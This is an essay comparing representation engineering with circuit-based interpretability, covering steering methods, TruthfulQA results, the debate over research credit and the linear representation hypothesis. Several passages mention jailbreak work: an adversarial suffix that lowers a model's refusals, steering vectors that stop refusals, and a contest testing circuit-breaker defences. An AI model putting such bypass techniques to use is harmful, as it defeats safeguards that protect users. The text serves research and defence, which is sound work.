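# What Representation Engineering Owes to Circuit Research, and Whether the Two Can Be Scored Separately

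## The two research traditions and the dispute over their record

Representation engineering, or RepE, is a family of methods for reading and changing the internal activity of neural networks, chiefly large language models. Its users find a pattern of activity that is associated with a concept such as honesty, measure how strongly the pattern is present, and strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. Circuit research is an older effort to explain networks by working out which of their parts compute what. Both belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

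Since 2023 some researchers have presented RepE as the better of two rival approaches and cited its successes as a reason to spend less on circuit research. Others answer that RepE uses ideas from circuit research. If so, the two approaches do not have fully separate records to compare. The disagreement is partly about history and partly about technique.

### Activations, directions, features and circuits

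A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The output is a single number called an activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change from input to input.

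*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cars. The neuron takes its input from earlier detectors of windows and wheels, and responds when the windows are at the top of its field of view and the wheels at the bottom. The presence of a car is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. The window detectors, the wheel detectors, the car neuron and the weights between them form a circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

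In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs, rather than keeping a pure car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and explain it as a way to fit more features into a limited number of neurons. To tell whether this layer registers a car, a researcher has to look at a weighted combination of several neurons. Such a combination is a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in the layer.

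Suppose the layer has only three neurons and the car direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an image produces the activations (3, 4, 1), the strength of the car feature is their dot product with the direction, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5. Steering changes the activations while the network runs, here by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction. Adding twice the direction gives (4.2, 5.6, 1) and raises the strength to 7, so the later layers receive roughly what they would from a more car-like image. Subtracting five times the direction from the original activations instead leaves (0, 0, 1) and reduces the strength to zero.

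Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector along for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), working at the AI company Anthropic, call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original code and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The paper also points out that rotating the whole space, and the matrices that touch it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. No single coordinate is therefore special, and it is natural to look for concepts in directions instead. A steering vector is added to the stream in the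 same way as a layer's output.

### Circuit research as reverse engineering

*Zoom In* was the first in a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. In it, Olah and colleagues proposed studying neural networks the way early cell biologists studied living things under the microscope, by picking out small parts and examining each one closely. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits recur in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim at the time.

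Their work on curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, shows the standard of proof they wanted. They generated images that excite the neurons most and found curves. When they rotated real images, one detector stopped responding as the next in the family started. They worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set weights by hand to follow the same procedure, and the resulting detector behaved much like the original. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are edited, which makes statements about circuits falsifiable. They acknowledged that, in exchange, such statements cover far less than the behaviour of a whole model.

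Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models. They compared the work to reverse-engineering a finished binary, the machine-readable form of a program, into source code that a human can read. They studied transformers with at most two layers, built only from attention (the component that moves information between tokens). GPT-3 at the time had 96 layers and also used a second kind of component, the MLP layer. In the small models they found "induction heads", attention components that help a model continue patterns from earlier in its prompt. They reported much less success with MLP layers and called that a major weakness. Critics have objected ever since that the aim was to recover something like a program, but the evidence came from very small models.

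### Representation engineering as the study of populations

Zou, Phan and colleagues named RepE in *Representation Engineering* (2023) and described it as a "top-down" approach. The unit of analysis is the representation, a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the researcher sets aside the lower-level mechanisms.

Zou and colleagues take the contrast from cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition through connections between neurons in circuits. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it through representational spaces implemented by populations of neurons. They place mechanistic interpretability, the usual name for circuit research and related work, on the Sherringtonian side. In their account, that view has explained simple mechanisms but has had less success with complex ones,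 and the Hopfieldian view shows more promise for higher cognition. In a talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, the paper's lead author, Andy Zou, offers an analogy from physics: the ideal gas law predicts pressure and temperature without anyone tracking the particles.

Neuroscientists have not settled the matter in their own field. The organisers of a 2023 CCN workshop, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, wrote that the Hopfieldian approach had yet to incorporate the circuit mechanisms that give rise to representational spaces, and they left open whether the two views could merge. The analogy also fits artificial networks only loosely. *Zoom In* treats features as directions, which may span many neurons, and its glossary defines a representation as the space of activations of an entire layer. Both traditions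 therefore study patterns across populations of neurons. Once a direction has been found, circuit researchers ask which weights produce it and which later parts of the network use it, while RepE researchers measure it and change it.

Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits could not fully explain a network, even in principle. Image networks with residual connections, the design that the residual stream comes from, keep working surprisingly well when experimenters delete entire layers, and later studies found similar robustness in language models. Zou and colleagues call these findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. That claim seems too strong. If the residual stream is a sum, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, deleting one layer removes one term and leaves open every path that bypasses that layer. Such a network can survive the loss even if circuits do much of the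 computation, provided the remaining paths carry enough of it. The deletions do make it less likely that an account of one small component will explain how the model behaves overall.

### How RepE reads and steers a model

The reading procedure is called linear artificial tomography, by analogy with a brain scan. It starts with a prompt template that evokes the concept. For truthfulness, the template presents a question with an answer, tells the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in the answer, and stops just before the model would state that amount. The researchers feed in many question-and-answer pairs and record the activations at the last token. When Zou and colleagues studied how pleasant a described scenario is, feeding in the scenarios without a template greatly reduced accuracy.

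For a behaviour such as honesty, they vary the instruction instead. They place the same statement after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person in one run and a dishonest person in the other, and record activations at every token of the response.

Next they pair up the recorded vectors, subtract one member of each pair from the other, and normalise the differences. Subtraction cancels much of what the two members share, such as the wording of the template. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The first principal component of the differences is the "reading vector". PCA begins by subtracting the average, so if every difference ran from dishonest to honest, this would also remove what the differences have in common. For behaviours, Zou and colleagues prevent this by flipping the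 sign of every second difference.

Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. The dot product of the reading vector with the activations for a new text gives a score, as in the car example. Zou and colleagues call the procedure unsupervised because PCA uses no labels, although they use labelled examples to decide which end of the direction means "true" and which layer to read. With so few examples, the first component captures a superficial property of the sample in some runs, and accuracy drops well below the average.

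Control uses the same vectors. If $R$ stands for the current activations and $v$ for the vector, the simplest operation is addition or subtraction, $R' = R \pm v$, with a coefficient to set the strength. Projection removes whatever component of $R$ lies along $v$:

$$R' = R - \frac{R^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}\,v$$

The example above used this step to change (3, 4, 1) to (0, 0, 1). A conditional variant adds or subtracts $v$ depending on the sign of the current reading, which amplifies whichever tendency the model already has.

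A reading vector is limited because it shifts activations the same way for every input. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried a "contrast vector", which they compute for each input by running it under two opposed prompts and taking the difference in activations. This more than triples the computation needed to answer a question. Their remaining method, LoRRA, moves the extra computation into training. It fine-tunes small add-on matrices until the model's activations are close to those a contrast vector would have produced. The matrices are then merged into the model, so they add no computation when it answers.

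A direction that predicts a concept accurately may have little effect on the model's output. In the test on pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding the direction. Logistic regression, a supervised classifier, predicted the labels best, but strengthening or suppressing its direction barely changed what the model wrote. A direction computed from the words "love" and "hate" did well at both predicting the labels and steering the model, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The direction found by PCA had a marked effect on all the measures. Zou and colleagues therefore treat prediction as evidence of correlation only, and call for interventions to support causal claims.

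### The TruthfulQA result

The best-known number in the paper comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the standard multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Zou and colleagues used the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model family, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Zou and colleagues first tested reading alone. They extracted a truthfulness direction from one of three small sources: 50 examples from a different question set, 5 examples that the 13-billion model wrote itself, or the benchmark's 6 sample questions with false answers added. For each test question, they then picked the option that scored highest along that direction. The standard method averaged 32.3% across the three model sizes, while reading averaged 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7%, depending on the source. Zou and colleagues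 conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and often give answers that depart from it, which the researchers describe as dishonesty.

Part of that gap closes without any access to activations. Asking the models to rate the truthfulness of each option in words raised the average to 47.2%. The 70-billion-parameter model rose from 29.9% to 59.2%, while reading its activations gave 65.9% to 69.8%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, asking gave 50.3% and reading gave 49.6% to 54.2%, so the two methods hardly differed. The low standard scores reflect the scoring method as much as hidden knowledge.

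The steering experiment used the standard test again, this time with the aim of raising the model's own score. The opposed prompts were instructions to give a truthful answer and an untruthful one. The baseline was a variant of activation addition, an earlier steering method by Turner and others.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
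| Activation addition (variant) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The contrast vector produced the gain of 18.1 percentage points reported in the paper's introduction, using the 13-billion-parameter model. The result was the best on the benchmark at the time and brought a small open model close to GPT-4. Prompting the model to be truthful had not raised the standard score. The plain reading vector, the form of RepE people usually have in mind, added 6.5 points. Llama 2 is long out of date, and the figures now matter mainly as an early entry in RepE's record.

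### The dispute

The rivalry was still mild in 2023. An appendix to *Representation Engineering* compares the two approaches, associating bottom-up work with small chunks, mechanisms and neurobiology, and top-down work with large chunks, functions and psychology. Zou and colleagues argue there that reducing a complex system to its mechanisms tends to lose emergent phenomena, which appear only at the level of the whole, and that tampering with low-level parts has diffuse effects that are hard to foresee. "Representation engineering is not applied mechanistic interpretability," they write, any more than biology is applied chemistry. They allow for overlap and call for research of both kinds. The comparison with biology supports their point about levels of explanation, but it does not show that RepE owes nothing to mechanistic interpretability, since biologists use chemists' instruments and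 findings every day.

The tone had changed by May 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the RepE paper, and Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) in AI Frontiers. They wrote that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" despite more than a decade of effort and many millions of dollars. They were responding to a split among the large laboratories. Google DeepMind had just lowered the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into many candidate features. A month after that decision, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more interpretability research.

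Hendrycks and Hiscott's case is partly theoretical. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. They reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed so large a model. An explanation short enough to grasp will leave out the rare cases, where the risks often lie. They also repeat the layer-removal argument.

The rest of the AI Frontiers article lists disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, hardly changed when experimenters set some of a network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a second dataset. A months-long study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, found components for one task, but they performed worse when the task's format changed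 slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. By contrast, the article credits RepE with making models forget dangerous knowledge, making them more honest and more robust against attack, and editing their values. On this argument, circuit research deserves fewer resources, and safety planners should assume it will fail.

Representation engineering has had some practical success. In the 2023 paper, a nonsense suffix that attackers append to harmful requests cut the refusal rate of Vicuna, another open model, to 16%. Conditional steering along a harmfulness direction raised it to 83%, while the share of harmless requests that the model followed fell from 98% to 92%. Zou's talk describes a later training method, "circuit breaking", which disrupts the representations that lead to harmful output. Despite its name, it is unrelated to circuits in the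 sense above. In a public contest run by Gray Swan AI, a company where Zou works, some models trained this way were still unbroken after a month, while the other entrants were broken within about an hour. The contestants could only send prompts, and Zou expected that people with access to a model's internals could still get past the protection.

Yet the article applies different tests to its two sides. Most of the failures it lists are explanations that did not hold up, and all of the successes are interventions that worked. It also counts saliency maps among mechanistic interpretability's failures, although the 2023 paper had discussed them under a separate heading. In *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post written in reply, the poster asks why the two methods should compete and cites Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 Anthropic demonstration in which researchers amplified a single sparse-autoencoder feature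 and the model turned nearly every conversation towards the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers were steering the model along a direction they had found with a tool from circuit research. A commenter on the post was less impressed by a similar Anthropic experiment, in which researchers had to multiply one group of features by eight and another by minus two to change an answer. If the features were clean, the commenter argued, switching off the unwanted group should have been enough.

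### Why ancestry bears on the verdict

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that circuit research should be judged by its track record. A field's track record includes what others built with its ideas. If RepE's results depend on ideas from circuit research, then part of the TruthfulQA gain is a return on circuit research, which the description "roughly nonexistent" omits. If RepE's developers got those ideas elsewhere, the gain does not affect circuit research's record. Whether to cut resources, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, is a separate question. A field that supplied useful ideas in 2021 may have none left, so even a proven debt would not by itself justify more money.

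Four ideas are repeatedly proposed as debts that RepE owes to circuit research: networks represent concepts as directions, they pack in more features than they have dimensions, swapping activations between runs can test causes, and adding a difference of activations can steer a model. RepE plainly uses some of these ideas. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey by supporters of the approach, states that RepE is built on the first. But using an idea does not establish that RepE owes it to a particular group.

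In their 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues mostly credit work outside circuit research. For the idea that representations have meaningful structure, they cite word embeddings, the numerical codes for words that became popular around 2013, and a neuron that tracks sentiment in product reviews. For finding and editing concepts, they cite classifiers trained on activations, work on image generators, methods for erasing concepts, and activation addition. They present circuit research chiefly as the approach they want to move beyond. They may have used more or less of this earlier work than their citations suggest.

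Much of what they do cite belongs to academic interpretability, a third possible source of RepE's ideas. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this field back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks learn representations distributed over many units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman used PCA to track how the internal states of a small recurrent network, an early design that processes a sentence word by word, changed with each word. Thirty-two years later, RepE also applied PCA to a network's internal states to get its reading vectors. From about 2016 to 2019, researchers in language processing trained many probes, simple classifiers that test whether a property such as syntactic category can be recovered from a layer's activations. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), that community grew up mostly unaware of the mechanistic work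 on vision models, and circuit researchers later adopted probing. An idea that RepE shares with circuit research may therefore have come to both from an older source.

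## What it means for one line of research to rest on another

The claim that RepE rests on circuit research could mean several things. RepE might work only if an idea from circuit research is true, or its developers might have learned the idea there. They might use circuit researchers' tools, some of them might also do circuit research, or they might need circuit research to explain why steering works. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others, so each needs its own test.

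| Kind of dependence | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical presupposition | The method fails if the idea is false. | Find cases where the idea is false and try the method there. |
| Historical descent | The method's authors got the idea from the other field. | Check dates, drafts, citations and the authors' own accounts, and look for other routes by which the idea could have reached them. |
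| Use of tools | People who apply the method use software, data or procedures from the other field. | Take the tool away and see what it costs to replace. |
| Shared people | The same researchers work in both fields. | Compare author lists and careers. |
| Later explanation | The other field explains why the method works, after people have begun using it. | See whether the explanation predicts something that users of the method did not know. |

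Smallpox vaccination shows that one line of work can rest on another in some senses but not in others. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner gave a boy cowpox, a mild disease, to protect him against smallpox. This can work only if the body's defences against cowpox also stop smallpox, so vaccination logically presupposes a fact about immunity. But immunologists had no part in inventing it, and only began to work out why it protects people about a century later. The idea came from country people, who believed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox were safe from smallpox. To check the result, Jenner exposed the boy to smallpox by variolation, an older practice of inoculating people with matter from smallpox sores. Jenner had carried out variolations before, so vaccination took both a tool and a practitioner from the older method.

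An idea can also lead to a discovery that does not depend on it. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine using a theory that treated heat as an indestructible fluid. Physicists later abandoned that theory but kept his result.

For RepE, later explanation is the easiest of the five to establish. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied vectors that make chat models refuse a request or stop refusing. It adapted circuit methods to trace how a vector's effect spreads through the later layers, and found that a small fraction of the model's connections carries most of the effect. Using these results, the researchers could set most of a vector's entries to zero with little loss. Users learned something new from the explanation, but the vectors had worked before anyone had it.

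Explaining a method in terms of smaller parts does not make it a branch of the field that studies those parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the general point with an example from biology. One scientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in a larger mechanism, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real, and the researcher's purpose determines which one matters. Williams and colleagues use this argument to reject the charge that circuit research is reductionist. It works equally well against any claim that RepE's steering methods become part of circuit research once circuit researchers explain them.

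The two fields also share people. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's 2022 paper, and two papers that anticipated parts of RepE. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote a well-known circuit study of GPT-2, a 2022 paper on finding a truth direction without labels, and at least three 2021 papers with Dan Hendrycks. Neel Nanda co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and later the 2024 paper showing that a single direction controls refusal. But *Representation Engineering* has 21 authors, none of whom co-wrote *Zoom In* or *Toy Models of Superposition*. People who worked in both fields could have brought ideas from either one to the other, but the overlap doesn't show that they did.

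### The shared-credit argument

People who answer Hendrycks and Hiscott by pointing to RepE's origins are relying on an argument with three premises:

1. RepE uses certain ideas, such as the idea that concepts correspond to directions.
2. The circuits tradition originated those ideas or made them usable.
3. Whoever supplies a needed idea earns part of the credit for what it yields.

If all three premises hold, the circuits tradition shares RepE's record, and AI Frontiers was wrong to credit RepE's successes to RepE alone. But the argument is weak because the first premise is about ideas that RepE uses, while the third is about ideas it needs. Carnot, for example, used the fluid theory of heat to reach a result that did not need it.

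### Does RepE need the ideas?

The strongest case that representation engineering (RepE) rests on circuit research concerns the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Bartoszcze and colleagues argue that adding and projecting out vectors would not work well if features such as sentiment or style were far from linear. Changing one attribute might then change others unpredictably. But they find much better support for a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, than for the strong form, that all are. To steer a model towards honesty, a researcher needs a usable direction for honesty, but the model doesn't also have to represent chess positions or grammar linearly. RepE therefore presupposes much less than the general theory *Zoom In* proposed, in which features are the basic units of networks.

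A sceptic can go further and argue that steering works even where the weak form fails. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tests this statistically. If a steering vector encodes its concept, decomposing the vector with a sparse autoencoder should reveal the feature for that concept more often than chance. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

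The result counts against treating successful steering as proof that a vector has captured a concept. It is weaker evidence that steering needs no linear features, because researchers train sparse autoencoders on ordinary activations, which steering vectors do not resemble, so the autoencoder may have missed features that were there. A better test would start with a concept that a model has been shown to represent non-linearly. If adding a vector still gave precise control over that concept, steering would not depend on linear representation. If control broke down there but worked for linear concepts in the same model, the dependence would hold.

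Superposition looks even less like something RepE presupposes. Bartoszcze and colleagues treat it as both supporting and complicating RepE. Overlapping features give researchers a reason to read whole patterns of activity instead of single neurons. But the overlap also means that pushing along one direction can disturb other concepts, and that two interventions applied together may strengthen or cancel each other. If every concept had its own perpendicular direction, these side effects should shrink and steering should become easier. RepE can therefore succeed without superposition being true, though its users may need to know about superposition to understand their failures.

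### Did the circuits tradition supply them?

The main objection to saying that representation engineering rests on circuit research is that academic researchers already had the ideas. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe the history of two communities that study language models, an academic one centred on the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and one that formed around circuit research. They write that circuit research was new in computer vision, where interpretability in 2020 mostly meant saliency maps, but that when it moved to language in 2021, its goals and methods were "a direct continuation of the existing field". They trace steering vectors to arithmetic on word vectors, and they date the first use of activation patching on neural networks to 2020, in papers from outside the circuits tradition.

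The answer also depends on what counts as circuit research. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic interpretability":

- research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research on a network's internals;
- any research by the community that grew up around the term;
- all interpretability research.

If mechanistic interpretability includes any study of a model's internals, RepE is part of it and there is no debt to discuss. Limiting the term to causal work would still include a good deal of academic research that circuit researchers had nothing to do with. The shared-credit argument assigns credit to a group of people, so it needs to define the field by its community. But the boundary of that community is blurred too. In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda listed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability and credited it to a paper on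 editing facts in language models, but he placed the paper outside the field.

Defenders of the premise can still rely on the words "made them usable". Even if circuit researchers did not invent an idea, they may have stated it clearly, tested it and released code that let others apply it. Crediting them for this is reasonable, but the claim is hard to check. A convincing case would need a dated history of each idea, showing who stated it, who tested it and when people began to use it. The premise would hold even for an old idea if its use spread only after a circuits publication and the people who adopted it were reading that publication.

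### Does supplying an idea earn credit?

The third premise can prove too much. RepE's standard procedure depends on principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson published in 1901, yet nobody would cite the TruthfulQA result as a reason to fund more work on PCA. A defender can reply that circuit research is an active programme whose returns are in question, while PCA has long been freely available. This reply helps somewhat, but a defender who makes it also concedes that an idea earns less credit once anyone can use it.

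A more damaging objection is that the circuits tradition may have supplied an idea without making any difference to the outcome, if RepE's developers could easily have got it from academic papers instead. Part of the disagreement is about what credit is for, which no experiment can settle. Historians can still investigate whether the idea would have reached RepE anyway, and how much later. The best evidence would be a group that arrived at the same method with no contact with circuit research.

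### Whom the RepE paper credits

The related-work section of *Representation Engineering* is the most direct evidence of where its authors believed their ideas came from. Its main credits are these:

- Word vectors: Mikolov and others (2013), for finding that word embeddings capture associations between meanings and can combine them. Later papers found gender bias and commonsense moral judgements in embeddings.
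- Image models: several groups between 2015 and 2021, for locating concepts inside image generators and using them to edit pictures.
- Concept activation vectors: Kim, Wattenberg and others (2018), alongside three other groups, for locating concepts as directions in a network's activations.
- Probing: Alain and Bengio, and a 2022 survey by Yonatan Belinkov. Elazar and others (2021) showed that projecting a probe's direction out of the activations can damage performance on selected tasks.
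- Truth directions: Burns and others (2022), for identifying representations of truthfulness by requiring logically consistent answers.
- Inference-time intervention: Li and others (2023), with Wattenberg again among the authors, for finding directions that affect a model's output and editing activations to make its answers more truthful.
- ActAdd: Turner and others (2023), for capturing a concept as the difference between activations on individual inputs. This is the original form of activation addition.
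- Superposition: *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), for the point that networks spread representations over many neurons. It shares the credit with Hinton's 1984 work and two papers on vision models.

The last item is the only one in which Zou and colleagues use an idea from the circuits tradition, and even there they also cite an older source. They use the idea to criticise feature visualisation, the practice of generating inputs that excite a single neuron. They cite other work on circuits, including *Zoom In*, but as examples of what that approach has found.

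The representation engineering paper ends its paragraph on emergent structure in embeddings and vision models by stating that it builds on this "long line of work". Its paragraph on truth directions, inference-time intervention and ActAdd ends with a similar phrase. Its paragraph on mechanistic interpretability contains no such acknowledgment.

Zou and colleagues look entirely outside machine learning for their causal tests, where a debt to activation patching would be easiest to suspect. They recommend removing a pattern of activity to see whether performance suffers, and compare this to lesion studies in neuroscience. They also recommend removing a concept and then restoring the activity to see whether performance recovers, as geneticists do in rescue experiments. By the paper's own account, RepE developed from academic interpretability, ActAdd and analogies with the life sciences.

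### The "no analogue" claim and Belinkov's complaint

Zou and colleagues go further in the introduction, writing that the Hopfieldian view, which explains cognition through representational spaces, "currently has no analogue in machine learning". In a 2023 social media post, Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, the main academic workshop on analysing language models, called the paper important but complained that it failed to engage with "a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the missing work included direct precedents and improved baselines.

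The paper's own related-work section contradicts the "no analogue" claim, if that claim is read literally. Researchers who find a concept as a direction across a whole layer, and then move activations along it, are already studying representational spaces. Machine learning may have lacked a programme that combined reading and control of representations under one name. If so, Zou and colleagues can claim credit for organising a field, but not for discovering its central idea.

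Belinkov's complaint is also too sweeping if it means the paper cites none of the older work. The current version cites Belinkov's survey of probing and the paper by Elazar and others. However, Zou and colleagues have revised the paper since 2023, so its references may differ from those Belinkov saw. Citations alone also don't show how the paper's method compares with earlier ones.

The complaint about comparisons has some support. *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a forum post replying to the blogger's essay, calls the paper's framing and method useful but argues that the paper does not show much added value over linear probes, an "extremely well known" technique. In Zou and colleagues' own comparisons, their method beat the 2022 technique of Burns and others by a wide margin on DeBERTa, an older language model. In the test on pleasant and unpleasant scenarios,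 a trained classifier predicted best but steered poorly. Their claim to have added something is therefore better supported for controlling a model than for reading its representations.

The shared-credit argument depends on who would receive the missing credit. Belinkov was defending academic interpretability. If the complaint is right, RepE owes more than its paper acknowledges, but the debt is to academic researchers, which makes the second premise harder to defend.

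Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless present the complaint as an example of the mechanistic interpretability community's unfamiliarity with earlier research. That places RepE inside the community whose approach it rejected. The classification makes some sense because they sort lead authors by network and background, separating those who entered through mechanistic interpretability or the associated AI alignment community from those with close ties to the ACL interpretability community. But by the same rule, one could credit the circuits tradition with RepE's record even if it had supplied none of RepE's ideas, so shared membership in a social network is not enough to support a claim of intellectual debt.

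### What citations can and cannot prove

A citation shows that the authors knew of a work by the time they finished that version of the paper, but not when they learned of it. They may have started from it, or found it while writing up and cited it out of courtesy. An explicit phrase such as "building on" is better evidence that the research developed from the earlier work, though authors also use such phrases to associate their work with respected research.

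Missing citations prove less, especially in this case. Zou and colleagues were presenting an alternative to circuit research, so they had little reason to dwell on what they had learned from it. Much of that research also appeared where academic citation habits are weak. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 the mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. The RepE paper's reference list includes eight posts from one of those venues, the AI Alignment Forum, so Zou and colleagues were reading at least some of what appeared there. They could have picked up a way of thinking about the residual stream, or a habit of testing ideas by intervening, without having a particular paper to cite.

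Influence can also pass through an intermediate source. Zou and colleagues credit ActAdd, so if its developers took their idea from circuit research, then circuit research influenced RepE indirectly, in a way RepE's own citations would not show. But steering vectors for language models predate ActAdd. Subramani and others published a version in 2022, and Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of word-vector arithmetic in both that version and ActAdd.

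## The linear representation hypothesis

Circuit researchers popularized the term "linear representation hypothesis" for the idea that concepts are directions, and supporters of RepE often cite this idea to explain why steering works. The hypothesis has several versions, and RepE requires only a weak one.

### Strong and weak forms

At its most ambitious, the hypothesis covers everything in an activation vector. If $f(x)$ is the vector that a model computes at some layer for the input $x$, then

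$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Each $a_i$ is a fixed direction, $z_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present in the input, and $M$ is the total number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which uses this formula, also requires that no $z_i$ is negative and that only a few are above zero for any one input. For a sentence about a French king, the vector might be the sum of a French direction, a royalty direction and a few others.

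The formula states the strong form of the hypothesis, which a single counterexample refutes. The weak form covers only some features and is very hard to refute. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) points out that supporters of the weak form can always say a concept that failed the test was not one of those features. The survey proposes testing one concept at a time and naming the model, layer and dataset. It also asks researchers to say whether they are claiming that a concept can be read from the activations or that the model uses it.

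*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two further claims, that an activation is a sum of directions and that a linear readout can recover each feature from the sum. The first can hold without the second when directions overlap, because a readout for one feature then also responds to some of the others.

### Three senses of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things researchers mean when they call a single concept linear. They consider the last step of a language model, which turns a context vector $\lambda$ into probabilities for the next word. Each word $y$ has its own vector $\gamma(y)$, and its probability is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^{\top}\gamma(y))$. In the table, $W$ is a concept such as male versus female, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are two words that differ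 only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen".

| Sense | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | All such word pairs differ in the same direction. | $\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0)=k\,\bar\gamma_W$, with $k>0$ |
| Measurement | A dot product gives the log-odds of $y_1$ over $y_0$. | $\log\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)}=\alpha\,\lambda^{\top}\bar\gamma_W$, with $\alpha>0$ |
| Intervention | Adding a vector to the context makes the concept more likely and leaves unrelated concepts alone. | $P(W=1\mid\lambda+c\,\bar\lambda_W)$ rises with $c$ |

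Suppose a model gives four words these made-up vectors: man (2, 1, 0), woman (2, 3, 1), king (5, 1, 2) and queen (5, 3, 3). Subtracting man from woman gives (0, 2, 1), and so does subtracting king from queen. Adding (0, 2, 1) to king therefore gives exactly the vector for queen. In a real model the match is approximate, and the usual test is whether "queen" is the word whose vector is nearest to the result.

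As an example of measurement, suppose the context "Long live the" has the vector (1, −1, 0). Its dot product with (0, 2, 1) is −2, which is the log-odds of "queen" over "king". If the next word must be one of the two, "queen" has a probability of about 12%.

Adding the vector (0, 1, 0) to the context twice changes the context to (1, 1, 0), which raises the log-odds to 2 and gives "queen" an 88% chance. The log-odds of "king" over "man" stay at 3, because king minus man is (3, 0, 2), which has a dot product of zero with (0, 1, 0). It would have been more natural to add (0, 2, 1), the direction found by subtraction. That also favours "queen", but it raises the log-odds of "king" over "man" from 3 to 5. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore be a poor one for changing it, because adding that direction can also change another concept, in this case royalty.

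Park and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a researcher can calculate one kind of direction from the other by correcting for how word vectors vary across the whole vocabulary. The correction is needed because training doesn't determine a unique geometry. Stretching the word vectors and shrinking the context vectors to match would leave every probability unchanged, so ordinary angles between concepts have no guaranteed meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

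In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Park and colleagues found a common direction for each of 27 concepts except the relation between a thing and its parts. The concepts included gender, verb forms and translation between languages. As they added more of the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

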